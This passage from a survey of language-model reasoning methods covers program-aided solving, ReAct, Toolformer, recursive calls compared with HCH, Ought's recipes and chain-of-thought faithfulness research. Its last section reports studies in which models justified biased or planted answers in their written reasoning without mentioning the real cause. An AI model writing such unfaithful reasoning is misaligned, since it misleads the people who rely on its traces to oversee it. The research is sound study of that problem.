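With Codex, this raised accuracy from 63.3% to 72.3% on GSM8K and from 48.5% to 58.9% on family relationships, compared with a chain of thought. It lowered accuracy from 72.5% to 63.0% on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions. Lyu and colleagues examined 70 StrategyQA questions that only the chain of thought got right. In 29% of them, the model had written invalid Datalog, probably because its training data contained little of the language. In 24%, it had generated subquestions without end. When the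 question was whether potatoes are native to Europe, the subquestions went from the Andes to the Western Hemisphere, the Solar System and eventually the "Omniverse". A solver also helps little when the hard part is recalling a fact.

Without the solver, the same prompts scored 21.5% on GSM8K, which agrees with what Gao and colleagues found. But accuracy on the robot tasks was just as high without the solver, because each line of the translation corresponds to an action in the plan, leaving almost nothing to compute.

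### What execution guarantees

Anyone who has the program can run it to confirm that it prints the given answer, whether or not that answer is right. *Logic-LM* (2023) takes a similar approach to logic problems and describes its reasoning as faithful provided that the model formulates the problem correctly. That condition conflates whether the program represents the question correctly with whether the answer follows from the program. When the formulation is bad, the program misrepresents the question, but the answer still follows from the program.

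Suppose the model takes "twice as many in the second" to mean that the clinic had used twice as many masks by the end of the second week:

```
ordered      = 12 * 24
first_week   = 75
used_in_all  = 2 * first_week    # twice as many
remaining    = ordered - used_in_all
print(remaining)
```

This program runs without errors and prints 138 every time. Its arithmetic is correct, and its comment quotes the problem. Finding the mistake requires comparing the third line with the original sentence, which the interpreter never receives.

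Codex made a mistake of this kind on a problem about a man who will lose 1.25 pounds a week if he eats Cheerios for breakfast, or gain 1.75 pounds a week if he eats donuts. The task is to find the difference between his two possible weights after five weeks. Codex's program multiplied each figure by five and subtracted one result from the other, giving 2.5 pounds. It should have added them, because one is a loss and the other a gain, so the correct answer is 15 pounds.

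Lyu and colleagues sorted 100 GSM8K failures by cause:

| Cause | Failures |
|---|---|
| Wrong subquestion | 49 |
| Right subquestion, wrong code | 24 |
| Misread wording, as with Martin | 12 |
| Output cut off, mostly after repeating itself | 7 |
| Mistake in the answer key | 5 |
| Missing subquestion | 3 |

Lyu and colleagues argue that a person could fix many of these errors by editing the subquestions, without knowing how to program. This is plausible for the wrong and missing subquestions, but not for the 24 cases where the subquestion was right and the code was wrong. The solver skips the comments, so someone who reads only the comments is reading text that had no effect on the answer. They also tried rejecting programs whose code didn't match the dependencies stated in the comments. Combined with a check that the dependencies were consistent, this lowered the GSM8K score by five points,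 even with a vote over 40 samples.

A right answer doesn't guarantee a sound program either. People with coding experience reviewed programs that had reached the right answer and judged 92% of those for word problems fully correct. For StrategyQA the figure was 66.7%. A lower figure is expected there because the answers are yes or no, so a bad program has an even chance of being right. Lyu and colleagues also acknowledge that the translation stage remains opaque, because the program shows how the solver got the answer but not why the model wrote that program. Finding out whether a trace reflects the model's own processing takes other tests.

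Translation is also a weak point in later solver systems. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists brittle translation among their main limitations, along with exponentially growing searches and the loss of information when a problem is converted into symbols. One system it describes translates each problem several times and takes a majority vote. That should help with random errors but not with a sentence that the model usually misreads. *Symbolic-Neural Soft-Logic Reasoning* (2026) loosens the logic when a model has mistranslated a problem or the problem has no unique answer.

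Developers can also use execution to select training data. The method in *Diverse Reasoning Paths Matter* (2026) turns written solutions into symbolic form, runs them, and keeps those whose result matches the known answer. This catches bad arithmetic, but like STaR's filter, it also accepts solutions that reach the right number through wrong steps.

### Tools that return information

An interpreter can only work with what the program contains, so the model needs another source for facts it never learned. In *MRKL Systems*, Karpas, Abend and colleagues (2022) proposed a general design that combines language models with separate modules for knowledge and exact reasoning. MRKL, pronounced "miracle", stands for Modular Reasoning, Knowledge and Language. AI21 Labs built a version called Jurassic-X.

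Looking things up changes the order of work, because what to look up next can depend on what the last search returned. PAL's programs run only when they are complete. Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, instead had the model alternate between reasoning and acting. It writes a thought and then an action, such as a search. A program carries out the action and adds the result, called an observation, to the prompt. For the question about Nikola Tesla's age and the element with that atomic number, a run might go like this:

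| Round | Thought | Action | Observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | I need Tesla's age when he died. | `search[Nikola Tesla]` | He was born on 10 July 1856 and died on 7 January 1943. |
| 2 | He was 86, so I need element 86. | `search[Element 86]` | Radon has atomic number 86. |
| 3 | The answer is radon. | `finish[radon]` | none |

Formally, the model's set of possible actions grows from A to A ∪ L, where L is the set of all text it could write. A thought is an action in L. It changes only the prompt, and every later step can use it.

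Yao and colleagues tested the 540-billion-parameter PaLM model on HotpotQA and FEVER. HotpotQA questions require facts from at least two Wikipedia articles, and FEVER tasks involve checking a claim. The model could fetch the first five sentences of an article or find the next sentence containing a given phrase.

| Method | HotpotQA | FEVER |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 28.7% | 57.1% |
| Chain of thought | 29.4% | 56.3% |
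| Vote of 21 chains of thought | 33.4% | 60.4% |
| Actions without thoughts | 25.7% | 58.9% |
| ReAct | 27.4% | 60.9% |
| ReAct, then a vote if it doesn't finish | 35.1% | 62.0% |
| A vote, then ReAct if under half agree | 34.2% | 64.6% |

ReAct did slightly worse than a chain of thought on HotpotQA, even though it could read Wikipedia. To see why, Yao and colleagues read 50 wrong answers from each method:

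| Cause of failure on HotpotQA | Chain of thought | ReAct |
|---|---|---|
| Made-up facts or reasoning | 56% | 0% |
| Faulty reasoning, including getting stuck in a loop | 16% | 47% |
| Search found nothing useful | not applicable | 23% |
| Answer right but worded differently | 28% | 29% |

Searching kept ReAct from failing because of invented facts, but the method often repeated the same thought and action, and it rarely recovered from a bad search. Its correct answers were more trustworthy, since 6% of them rested on made-up material, compared with 14% for chains of thought. Combining the two methods worked best because they fail in different ways. The best specialised systems still scored higher, at 67.5% and 89.5%.

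Thoughts helped more in tasks with many actions. In ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, ReAct completed 71% of games with the best of six prompts, while the same model without thoughts completed 45% with its best prompt. In a simulated online shop, ReAct bought a product that met every requirement 40.0% of the time, compared with 30.1% without thoughts and 59.6% for expert humans.

*On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) disputes the explanation for such gains. It attributes success in ALFWorld to the exemplars' similarity to the task, not to alternating thoughts with actions or to the content of the thoughts. Even swapping in synonyms made a difference. Yao and colleagues' results show some of this sensitivity, since their six prompts combined the same few exemplars in different ways and scored from 48% to 71%. But even the worst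 beat the best prompt without thoughts, so the exemplars can't easily explain the whole gap in that experiment.

### Learning when to call a tool

ReAct's exemplars show the model which tools it has and how to use them on that kind of task. Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Toolformer*, trained a model to decide for itself when to use a calculator, a calendar, a Wikipedia search, a translator or a question-answering system. The last two were themselves language models, and some later programs call the very model that wrote them. The training data came from ordinary web pages, in four steps:

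1. GPT-J read a page and proposed places to insert a tool call, following a few examples in its prompt.
2. A program ran each call and recorded the result.
3. The program kept a call only if its result made the following text easier to predict.
4. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-J on the pages with the surviving calls in place.

The third step uses the model's loss L, which is higher the worse the model predicts the next tokens. L⁺ is the loss when the model has the call and its result. L⁻ is the loss with no call or with a call but no result, whichever is lower. A call survives if

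L⁻ − L⁺ ≥ τ,

where τ is a threshold. In "Out of 1400 participants, 400 (or 29%) passed the test", a calculator's result for 400 / 1400 makes "29%" much easier to predict. On a page that mentions "85 patients (23%)", the model proposed dividing 85 by 23. The result, 3.70, made the rest of the text no easier to predict.

Nobody had to label which calls were useful, but the filter measures how much a call helps the model predict text, which isn't quite the same as relevance. The filter gave a good score to a search for "Fast train success" that returned a passage about a 1971 hit single. Schick and colleagues suggest that some such noise is useful because it teaches the model not to trust every result.

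On ASDiv, a set of easy word problems, GPT-J scored 7.5% before training and 40.4% after it. The original GPT-3, which is about 25 times as large, scored 14.0%. With tool calls switched off, the trained model scored 14.8%. Search helped the model less. On TriviaQA it reached 48.8%, compared with 65.9% for GPT-3, partly because it couldn't rephrase a failed query. It had also learned each call separately, so it couldn't use one tool's output as another's input, as the second search about Tesla requires. The method is also inefficient, since more than a million documents yielded only a few thousand useful calculator calls.

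### Reviewing agents that run code

By 2026 the two approaches had merged. *Deep Dive into the Abuse of DL APIs* (2026) describes agents that follow the ReAct loop with a code interpreter among their tools. Such an agent can write a program, run it, read the output or error message, and revise it. Running code still helps models that reason at length. In Ma and Zhang's experiment, programs corrected some majority votes that extra written samples rarely changed.

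A reviewer can rerun a program and get the same result, or test it on different numbers, neither of which is possible with a chain of thought. For example, if the clinic used 96 masks in the first week and 192 in the second, it would have none left. The correct program prints 0 when `first_week` is 96, while the program based on a misreading of "twice as many" prints 96. The test catches this error only if the reviewer has understood the sentence and worked out the right answer independently. A reviewer who misread the sentence the same way would expect 96 and pass the faulty program.

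In the log of a ReAct run, the observations come from Wikipedia and the thoughts come from the model, so a reader can tell which claims have a source. Yao and colleagues also found that a person could redirect a run by editing the model's thoughts.

These advantages shrink as the work gets larger. A reviewer can check five lines of code against a short problem in a minute, but nobody can check thousands of lines against a vague request that way. The reviewer then has to rely on tests, and Stroebl and colleagues found that code that passes a benchmark's standard tests often fails a more extensive set.

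Tool outputs can also introduce errors. If a search returns a page that is wrong or out of date, the final answer may be wrong even when every later step follows logically from that page. The same search may return a different page a month later, so a reviewer needs a saved copy of what the agent received.

The most serious difference from written reasoning is that code and tools can have real effects, so a mistake can do more than mislead a reader. Chen and colleagues gave the example of a generated program that deletes a directory, and they let their programs import only approved modules. They noted that this restriction might get in the way on other kinds of task. Yao and colleagues limited their agent to reading Wikipedia and using a shop where it couldn't make real purchases. An agent that can spend real money or change real files is much more useful, but replaying its log could repeat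 a purchase, and a reviewer who finds a mistake afterwards may be unable to undo it.

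## Recursive model calls and their resemblance to HCH

A program that calls tools can also call a language model, and that call can run the same program on a smaller question. This creates a tree of calls shaped like HCH, an imagined process in which a person answers a question by sending subquestions to copies of the same process.

### A function that calls itself

In this pseudocode, `split` and `respond` each make one model call:

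```
def answer(question, depth):
    notes = []
    if depth > 0:
        for sub in split(question):
            notes.append((sub, answer(sub, depth - 1)))
    return respond(question, notes)
```

Suppose the question is how many cells a frog has and the depth is 1. `split` might return two subquestions, the volume of the frog and the volume of a cell. The function answers each with a single call at depth 0, and `respond` divides the frog's volume by the cell's. At depth 2, the function would also split the two volume questions.

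If every question splits into three, a run at depth 4 answers 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 121 questions, with one call to `respond` for each. The 40 questions above the bottom level each also need a call to `split`, which brings the total to 161 calls unless a fixed rule does the splitting.

| In the program | In HCH |
|---|---|
| One run of `answer` | A node, where a person works on one question |
| The strings that `split` returns | The subquestions the person puts to copies |
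| `question` and `notes`, which are all that `respond` reads | The limited context each copy works from |
| `depth` | The number of levels below a node, which has no limit in the ideal version |
| The language model | The person, H |

With M for the model and Aₙ for the function at depth n, the counterpart of HCH(Q) = H(Q, HCH) is

A₀(Q) = M(Q), Aₙ(Q) = M(Q, Aₙ₋₁).

In HCH, copies can pass a question on forever. In this program, the depth falls by one at every level, so every run ends. If `split` just returns the original question, the model still has to answer it at the last level, and the earlier calls are wasted.

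*Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) formally defines the limited context. If x is everything the calls have written so far, the model reads only Π(x), the part that belongs to the current subproblem. Applying Π twice gives the same text as applying it once. When a subproblem ends, only its answer goes back to the parent.

### Who made the connection

Dohan and colleagues built recursion into their cascades, but their paper doesn't mention HCH, amplification or factored cognition. They did have some contact with alignment research, as they thank Ought's Andreas Stuhlmüller for discussions and cite a proposal to improve safety by making an AI system's hidden variables explicit.

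Ought's tutorial, *Factored Cognition Primer* (Stuhlmüller, Reppert and Stebbing, 2022), presents a function much like `answer` in a chapter called "Amplification" and lists Christiano and colleagues' 2018 paper among its references. Amplification is closely related to HCH because each round of perfect amplification adds a level to the HCH tree. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021), which Christiano co-authored, had already described a tree of book summaries as a form of iterated amplification.

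*Scaffolded LLMs as natural language computers* instead compares the model to a processor, its prompt to working memory, and the code that chains the calls together to a program.

### What the resemblance leaves out

Christiano proposed HCH as a way to specify a person's enlightened judgement, so any reason to trust its answers comes from the person at each node. `answer` replaces that person with a language model. The tree of calls has the same shape whether the model is careful, careless or trained to mislead, so the shape is no evidence that the answers reflect what anybody wants.

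The model also does less at each node than the person would. Hugh might spend a day on a question and can read one reply before deciding what to ask next, whereas `split` generates all its subquestions before any are answered. The trees are also much smaller. Christiano imagined ten levels with ten questions at each node, while the examples in Ought's tutorial stop at depth 2.

The `answer` function also doesn't update the model's weights, so a question that takes 161 calls now will take 161 the next time. In amplification, the tree's answers become training data, so the next model can do in one call what took this one a whole tree of calls.

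### Ought's recipes

Ought wanted people to be able to supervise the steps of a model's reasoning, and its tutorial teaches programmers to write those steps as recipes in Python. A tool called the Interactive Composition Explorer, or ICE, records each function call in a run and displays the calls as a tree in a web browser. Clicking a call shows its prompt, reply and code.

A recipe can run in several modes. In machine mode, GPT-3 usually supplies every answer. In augmented mode, a person starts from the model's answer and can change it. In human mode, a person types the answer at every node, as in Ought's earlier experiments with volunteers and in Mosaic, Ought's prototype web app for splitting questions recursively.

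The tutorial's example is the effect of creatine, a dietary supplement, on cognition. GPT-3 generated five subquestions, including "What is creatine?" and "How does creatine affect cognition?", the second of which repeats the original question. The answer at depth 0 was that creatine improves cognition in people with dementia. At depth 1 the answer was that the evidence is mixed, and at depth 2 that it is inconclusive. The deeper answers sound more careful, but nobody scored them, and all of them came from the same model's memory, with no outside sources.

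Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues (2023), in *Iterated Decomposition*, tested recipes on real work. They were building Elicit, Ought's research assistant, which answers questions about scientific papers. Their method is a loop:

1. A programmer writes a simple recipe and runs it on papers for which the right answers are already known.
2. For each wrong answer, the programmer looks through the run in ICE to find the step that failed.
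3. The programmer splits that step further, gives it more context or rewrites its prompt, and then runs the recipe again.

They started with a recipe in which a small model picked the most relevant paragraph and GPT-3 answered from it. These are the results on papers they had set aside for testing:

| Task | First recipe | Best recipe | Test items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say whether a medical trial used a placebo | 71% | 98% | 48 |
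| Describe the placebo | 25% | 65% | 20 |
| List the experiments in a paper | 40% | 70% | 50 |
| List the groups in each experiment | 55% | 86% | 50 |
| Say how well each group kept to its treatment | 53% | 70% | 135 |
| Answer questions about language-processing papers | 38% | 69% | 100 |

In the placebo study, the first recipe misclassified 14 trials, missing a placebo in each. The new recipe combined two approaches. One followed the way the researchers read a paper, listing the groups in the trial and asking whether any looked like a placebo group. The other asked about each paragraph separately and pooled the answers. The ICE traces showed that nearly all the gain came from the paragraph-by-paragraph questions. A plain keyword search detected placebos almost as well, scoring 94%, but described only 10% of them correctly.

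The second study covered experiments, groups and adherence to treatment. Most of the first recipe's mistakes on adherence were claims that the paper didn't mention it. In all 51 of these cases, the recipe had picked the wrong paragraph. The best fix was to score each paragraph by how unlikely GPT-3 was to reply that the answer wasn't there. Examples with expert answers then showed the model how much detail to give. Some extra steps made the results worse. For example, accuracy on adherence fell from 61% to 54% when the model had to narrow down the paragraphs it had selected.

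The third study used the same recipe on language-processing papers, with new exemplars, and the large gain is fair evidence that the recipe wasn't tuned to medical trials. But in all three studies, people designed the steps and knew the right answers, and most of the improvement came from finding the right passages in a long paper. HCH, by contrast, was supposed to help with questions whose answers nobody can check. Reppert and colleagues hoped that models would eventually write and debug recipes themselves, and they called nearly all decompositions so far "fairly simple", even those that make hundreds of calls.

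### Summarising books with a fixed split

Wu and colleagues used a simple rule to split a book into about 200 sections of roughly 600 tokens, and fine-tuned GPT-3 to do the summarising. The model summarises each section, then summarises those summaries in groups of 10 to 13, and continues until there is one summary of the whole book. This usually takes three levels above the section summaries. The prompt for each summary also includes summaries of earlier parts of the book.

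People wrote summaries for the model to imitate and compared pairs of its summaries. A second model learned to predict their preferences, and the summariser learned through reinforcement learning to write summaries that the second model scored highly. Someone judging a higher-level summary read only the summaries beneath it. Reading a whole book took over 12 hours on average and summarising it took another hour. Together these took more than 50 times as long as one of the small tasks.

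Human judgement shaped what the model does at every node, which makes this system closer to HCH than Ought's recipes are, but it is further from HCH in that no questions are chosen at the nodes.

The test used 40 popular books from 2020, too recent to be in the model's training data. Two people read each book and rated the summaries from 1 to 7. For the best model with 175 billion weights, just over 5% of summaries scored 6 and just over 15% scored 5. The average was well below that of human summaries, and many summaries read like lists of events. Whole-book summaries were also rated lower than the separate steps, because mistakes from every level end up in the final text. A judge who sees only the lower-level summaries can't tell that one of them is wrong, but a reader who doubts a statement can trace it down the tree to the original passage.

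### How errors add up

As with scratchpads, if each of 100 steps is right 99% of the time and errors are independent, all 100 are right only about 37% of the time. For the 121 questions in the depth-4 tree, this falls to 30%. That is the worst case for a tree, since `respond` may ignore a bad note, though it rarely can in a long calculation. EleutherAI, an open research group, had language models evaluate nested arithmetic expressions and found that mistakes increased with depth, which suggested that the individual steps had become too hard.

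Voting at each step helps a great deal if errors are independent. A majority of three answers is right with probability

p³ + 3p²(1 − p) = 0.9703 + 0.0294 = 0.9997

when p is 0.99, and 0.9997¹⁰⁰ ≈ 97%. So three times as many calls raise the chance of a perfect run from 37% to 97%.

Correlated errors can cancel this gain. Suppose the model always gets 98 of the steps right, but on each of the other two it gives the same wrong answer half the time. Its average accuracy is still 99% per step, and a single run gets both hard steps right 25% of the time. A majority vote of three is also right half the time on each hard step, so the chance of a perfect run stays at 25%, and adding more votes doesn't raise it.

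A separate call that checks each answer may not help either. Stuhlmüller and colleagues asked GPT-3 whether 6 was the right answer to the problem about Beth's cookies. 6 is correct, but the model gave "yes" a probability of only 7%, which rose to 32% when the prompt included the correct working.

### A million steps

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) tested step-by-step voting on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the puzzle takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. Models that wrote out all the moves themselves had done well with up to five or six disks but failed almost completely with more.

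In their system, each call makes one move. Its prompt contains the rules, a strategy, the current position and the previous move, and the model returns the next move and the new position. The program samples answers until one leads every other by k votes. If a single wrong answer competes with the right one, the probability of completing all s steps without an error is

P = (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)⁻ˢ.

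If one answer in 1,000 is wrong, accepting an answer once it leads by two votes gives a 35% chance of completing a million moves without error, and requiring a lead of three raises that to 99.9%. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves. Giving each call more moves would require far more samples, because samples seldom agree on a long list of moves.

Meyerson and colleagues used gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model without long reasoning, which had an error rate of about one in 1,000. With a required lead of three votes, the system made every move correctly.

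However, errors were not fully independent. In a trial that ran 10,000 steps twice, no step went wrong both times. Over the whole puzzle, independence would predict at most one or two steps where the first two votes were both wrong, but there were many more when long or badly formatted answers were counted. Answers over about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time. The system discarded answers that were too long or in the wrong format and sampled again, which removed some of these shared errors, but one step still took 18 rounds of voting.

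The result is strong evidence that a very long chain of model calls can be reliable when every step is small and well defined. It is little evidence that models can find the steps themselves, because the researchers put the strategy in every prompt and a short conventional program can solve the same puzzle. They supplied the strategy to separate carrying out a plan from thinking of one. The calls form a chain instead of a tree, since each passes its position to the next. A preliminary version came closer to HCH, with some calls recursively splitting a multiplication problem into two simpler ones and others voting on the best split. Meyerson and colleagues describe its results only as promising.

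They also argue that tiny steps are safer because each call receives little information, controls little and is easy to audit. Their experiment didn't test this, and a model has no opportunity to do harm by moving disks.

### Letting the model choose the split

Researchers had already trained models to open new contexts for themselves. In *Recursion of Thought* (2023), a model writes a special marker that sends a subproblem to a fresh context, and the parent context keeps only its subquestions and their answers. In *Recursive Language Models* (2025), Zhang, Kraska and Khattab got existing models to do something similar by giving them a Python session.

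The user's prompt, which may run to millions of tokens, goes into the session as a variable. The root model reads only a description of it, such as its length and first few words. It writes code to search the text, cut it up and call a model on the pieces, often in a loop. Most printed output stays in the session, and the root model gets back only a short extract. It continues until it stores a final answer.

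The maximum depth says how far calls can nest. At 0, the model has the session but can't call other models. At 1 it can make ordinary calls, and beyond that the calls get sessions of their own. For GPT-5, the calls went to the cheaper GPT-5-mini, so the nodes weren't all copies of one model as they are in HCH. In OOLONG, the answer depends on almost every line of a long list, and in OOLONG-Pairs it depends on almost every pair of lines. The averages below also cover a test on computer code and one on searching 1,000 documents:

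| Set-up | GPT-5: OOLONG | GPT-5: Pairs | GPT-5: average of four | Qwen3-Coder: OOLONG | Qwen3-Coder: Pairs | Qwen3-Coder: average of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 44.0 | 0.1 | 17 | 36.0 | 0.1 | 14 |
| Depth 0 | 36.0 | 43.9 | 56 | 43.5 | 17.3 | 43 |
| Depth 1 | 56.0 | 58.0 | 67 | 48.0 | 23.1 | 43 |
| Depth 2 | 56.5 | 65.5 | 70 | 26.0 | 19.0 | 42 |
| Depth 3 | 58.0 | 76.0 | 71 | 32.0 | 21.1 | 41 |

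On average, most of the improvement came from the session itself, before any recursion. On their own, the models couldn't do the document test because its 6 to 11 million tokens didn't fit in their prompts. For GPT-5, the first level of calls added about ten points and the next two added little, except on OOLONG-Pairs. Qwen3-Coder gained nothing on average from deeper recursion. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to mistakes in its code, which often made a run fail. When the calls also write code, each can fail in the same way.

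How the problems were split mattered a lot. On a set of long reasoning problems, GPT-5.2 alone solved 38.7%, the recursive version 50.6%, and the recursive version with hints on how to split the problems 65.6%. In mathematics, recursion cut the score from 26.0% to 5.6% when the model had to find the split itself, and hints raised it to 32.0%.

Training may improve this. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 8 billion weights on 1,000 recorded runs from Qwen3-Coder. The runs came from unrelated tasks, but the model's scores on the four tests still rose by a median of 28%. Cost is harder to control. A typical run cost less than giving the whole prompt to GPT-5, but a few runs in which the model had trouble finding an answer raised the average.

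### Tasks that may not split

Some tasks may have no good division into parts that fit in small contexts, which Wu and colleagues call a possible fundamental limit of decomposition. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks the heroine for her hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that he wants to dance, but the model had only the passage and some earlier summaries, and it wrote that he had proposed marriage. In a mystery novel, a detail may look trivial until the last chapter. A slow build-up of resentment may consist of hints that are each too small to include in any summary, so the theme never reaches the top-level summary.

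More context would fix the first of these problems. The models that Wu and colleagues used could read only 2,048 tokens at a time, while a later model could take in the whole chapter. Ought's tutorial suggests passing a subquestion along with the questions above it in the tree, so that whoever answers it knows its purpose. Each addition makes the answers better informed but the subtask harder for a person to check in isolation.

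A better split of the task can handle some interactions between distant parts of the input. In OOLONG-Pairs, summarizing each half separately would discard the pairs that span both halves. Code can instead label every line with a separate model call and then compare the labels, and this kind of program raised GPT-5's score from almost zero to 76.0. This works because a label preserves everything about a line that is needed to answer the question, but nobody has an equally compact label for something as subtle as a hint of resentment.

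*Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026) proves that every computable problem has a recursive decomposition. If each context can hold S tokens, recursive calls can solve problems whose number of steps is exponential in S, while a model with a single context would need that context to be exponentially long. Inactive contexts stay in external storage until the calls they depend on return.

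Any computation can be split into short questions, because any computation can run on a Turing machine, where the contents of a tape cell at step t depend only on that cell and its two neighbours at step t − 1. The question "what is in cell 40 at step 20?" therefore splits into three questions about step 19, each of which splits again until the questions reach the input. No call needs to read more than a few numbers and symbols. But naive recursion produces about 3.5 billion questions at the bottom level, and none of them would mean anything to a person who wanted to know why Elizabeth Bennet is angry.

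The theorem therefore shows that every computable task can be split into steps that each need only a small context. It leaves open whether there is a useful split that a model can find and a person can follow. Meyerson and colleagues raise the same question about their own method. They note that every model already runs as a sequence of tiny processor operations, and they hope that most tasks can be split into steps that still make sense in words and are larger than those operations but smaller than the whole problem.

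## Whether the written reasoning was faithful

A reasoning trace is faithful to the degree that it reflects the process behind the model's answer. A reader can check each step against the problem, but it is much harder to tell whether those steps produced the answer, because the model computes it through billions of numerical operations that nobody can read directly. If the trace is unfaithful, a reader can approve every step and still know little about why the model answered as it did.

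### Faithful, plausible and correct

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separated faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, and warned that researchers often confused the two. In one of their examples, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing explanation that has nothing to do with how the model made the prediction. Both properties differ from correctness, which is whether the steps are true and follow from one another.

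The problem about the clinic's masks can illustrate all three:

| What the trace contains | What produced the answer | Faithful? | Correct? | Plausible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 288 − 75 − 150 = 63 | That subtraction | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 288 − 150 = 138, leaving out the first week | That subtraction | Yes | No | To a careless reader |
| 288 − 75 − 150 = 63 | An answer key in the prompt | No | Yes | Yes |
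| "The key lists 63, so I'll answer 63" | An answer key in the prompt | Yes | Yes | Not as a solution |

The traces in the first and third rows are identical, so no reader could tell from the text which one is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg concluded that tests of faithfulness should not use people's opinions of an explanation, because anyone who could judge its faithfulness would already understand the model and wouldn't need the explanation.

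*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a study that traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. Part of the network looked up the rough sum of a number near 36 and a number near 60, while other parts calculated. When asked how it got the answer, the model wrote that it had added the digits and carried the one. This explanation correctly describes how to add but leaves out much of what the model did.

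By contrast, *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes a case in which a model's answer depended on a false step in its written reasoning. The model was asked what percentage of a people called Huhulians own at least four TVs, if 30% own a TV and 24% of those own at least four. The right answer is 7.2%. The researchers changed 24% to 20% in the model's reasoning and let the model continue. It calculated 6%, which wasn't among the options, and chose 4.67%.

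Jacovi and Goldberg also suggested asking how faithful a kind of explanation is for a particular model, task or type of input. They argued against a yes-or-no answer because any explanation simpler than the computation it describes leaves something out, so a critic can always find a case where it fails. They also advised testing any system described as faithful by design, which would include selection-inference.

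### What explanations looked like in 2022

In *The Unreliability of Explanations in Few-shot Prompting for Textual Reasoning*, Ye and Durrett (2022) had models explain answers to questions about short texts. In their simplest task, the text might contain the facts that Danielle is a student and that Mary hangs out with Danielle, among similar facts about other people. The question is who hangs out with a student, and a good explanation just repeats the two relevant facts.

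They checked whether each explanation matched the text and whether the answer followed from it. In these tests the model wrote its explanation before its answer:

| Model | Task | Right answer | Explanation matches the text | Answer follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | Simple facts | 46.8% | 59.2% | 64.8% |
| InstructGPT (GPT-3 tuned to follow instructions) | Simple facts | 58.4% | 72.8% | 64.8% |
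| InstructGPT | Hard HotpotQA questions | 62.0% | 79.6% | 91.2% |
| text-davinci-002 (a later OpenAI model) | Simple facts | 86.0% | 91.6% | 85.2% |

According to one HotpotQA text, a manga series had 24 volumes, but InstructGPT wrote that it had 64 chapters and answered 64. In another case, the model correctly wrote that George Atzerodt was born in 1835 and Andrew Johnson in 1808, then answered that Atzerodt was older.

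Neither check measures faithfulness. The manga answer may well have come from the incorrect figure of 64. The answer about Atzerodt is more suspicious because it contradicts the dates, but the model may have used the dates and compared them the wrong way round.

Poor explanations were still useful as a warning that an answer might be wrong. On 80% of the HotpotQA questions, either the explanation matched the text and the answer was right, or the explanation did not match and the answer was wrong. Ye and Durrett used automatic estimates of an explanation's reliability to decide how far to trust an answer, which improved results on all three of their tasks. But an explanation can help in this way without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg had imagined a system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. The highlights would help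 users make better decisions without showing how the system worked.

### Biases that the trace leaves out

Testing faithfulness requires changing something and seeing what happens to the answer. In the 2023 paper *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin and colleagues did this by planting biases in prompts. In one version, they reordered the options in the worked examples so that the right answer always had the same letter. According to Barez and colleagues, GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often picked that letter for new questions. When it was the wrong answer, the models wrote detailed arguments for it and never mentioned the pattern. Accuracy on a suite of tasks fell by as much as 36%.

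That figure is a maximum. For one such bias, where the answer to every example was "A", Radhakrishnan and colleagues cite a drop of only 4.7 points with chain-of-thought prompting in Turpin and colleagues' results. They also describe a more troubling result, in which models justified answers biased against certain demographic groups without mentioning the bias.

The test is to compare the distribution of answers without the planted feature b, p(A | Q), to the distribution with it, p(A | Q, b), and check whether the trace T mentions b. As the post *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* explains, if the question affected the answer only through the trace, prompts that led to equivalent traces should lead to the same answers. So when the answers shift with b and none of the traces mention it, b must be affecting the answers in a way the traces don't report.

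This is good evidence that a trace has left out a cause. It doesn't show that the steps in the trace had no effect, and it can only find biases that a researcher has thought to plant. A trace that mentions b may still be unfaithful in other ways.

### Editing the trace

Lanham and colleagues changed the trace instead of the question. They used a model with 175 billion weights, tuned as an assistant, and sampled 100 traces for each question in eight multiple-choice tests. Each of their four edits targets a different way in which a trace could be misleading:

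| Edit | What it tests | What it can't settle |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the trace off after each sentence and ask for the answer | Whether the model had already settled on an answer | Whether the sentences that remain are a true account |
| Insert a mistake and let the model continue | Whether the model ignores its trace | Whether it noticed the mistake and worked around it |
| Have a model that can't see the question reword the start of the trace | Whether the exact wording carries hidden information | Whether the choice of what to mention does |
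| Replace the trace with dots | Whether extra passes through the network explain the gain | Whether other models can use such passes |

The first two edits gave very different results on different tests. The scores below are roughly the average rate at which an edit changed the answer, so 0 means that it never did:

| Test | Cutting off | Inserting a mistake | Accuracy without a trace | Accuracy with one |
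|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ling and colleagues' algebra problems | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA (logic questions) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| MMLU | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68% | 71% |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% | 66% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

On school science questions, the model nearly always gave the same answer however its written reasoning was changed. On algebra, it needed most of the reasoning steps to reach its answer. But a model can rely on its reasoning without becoming more accurate. On LogiQA, the reasoning changed many answers but raised accuracy by only one point, and on HellaSwag it lowered accuracy.

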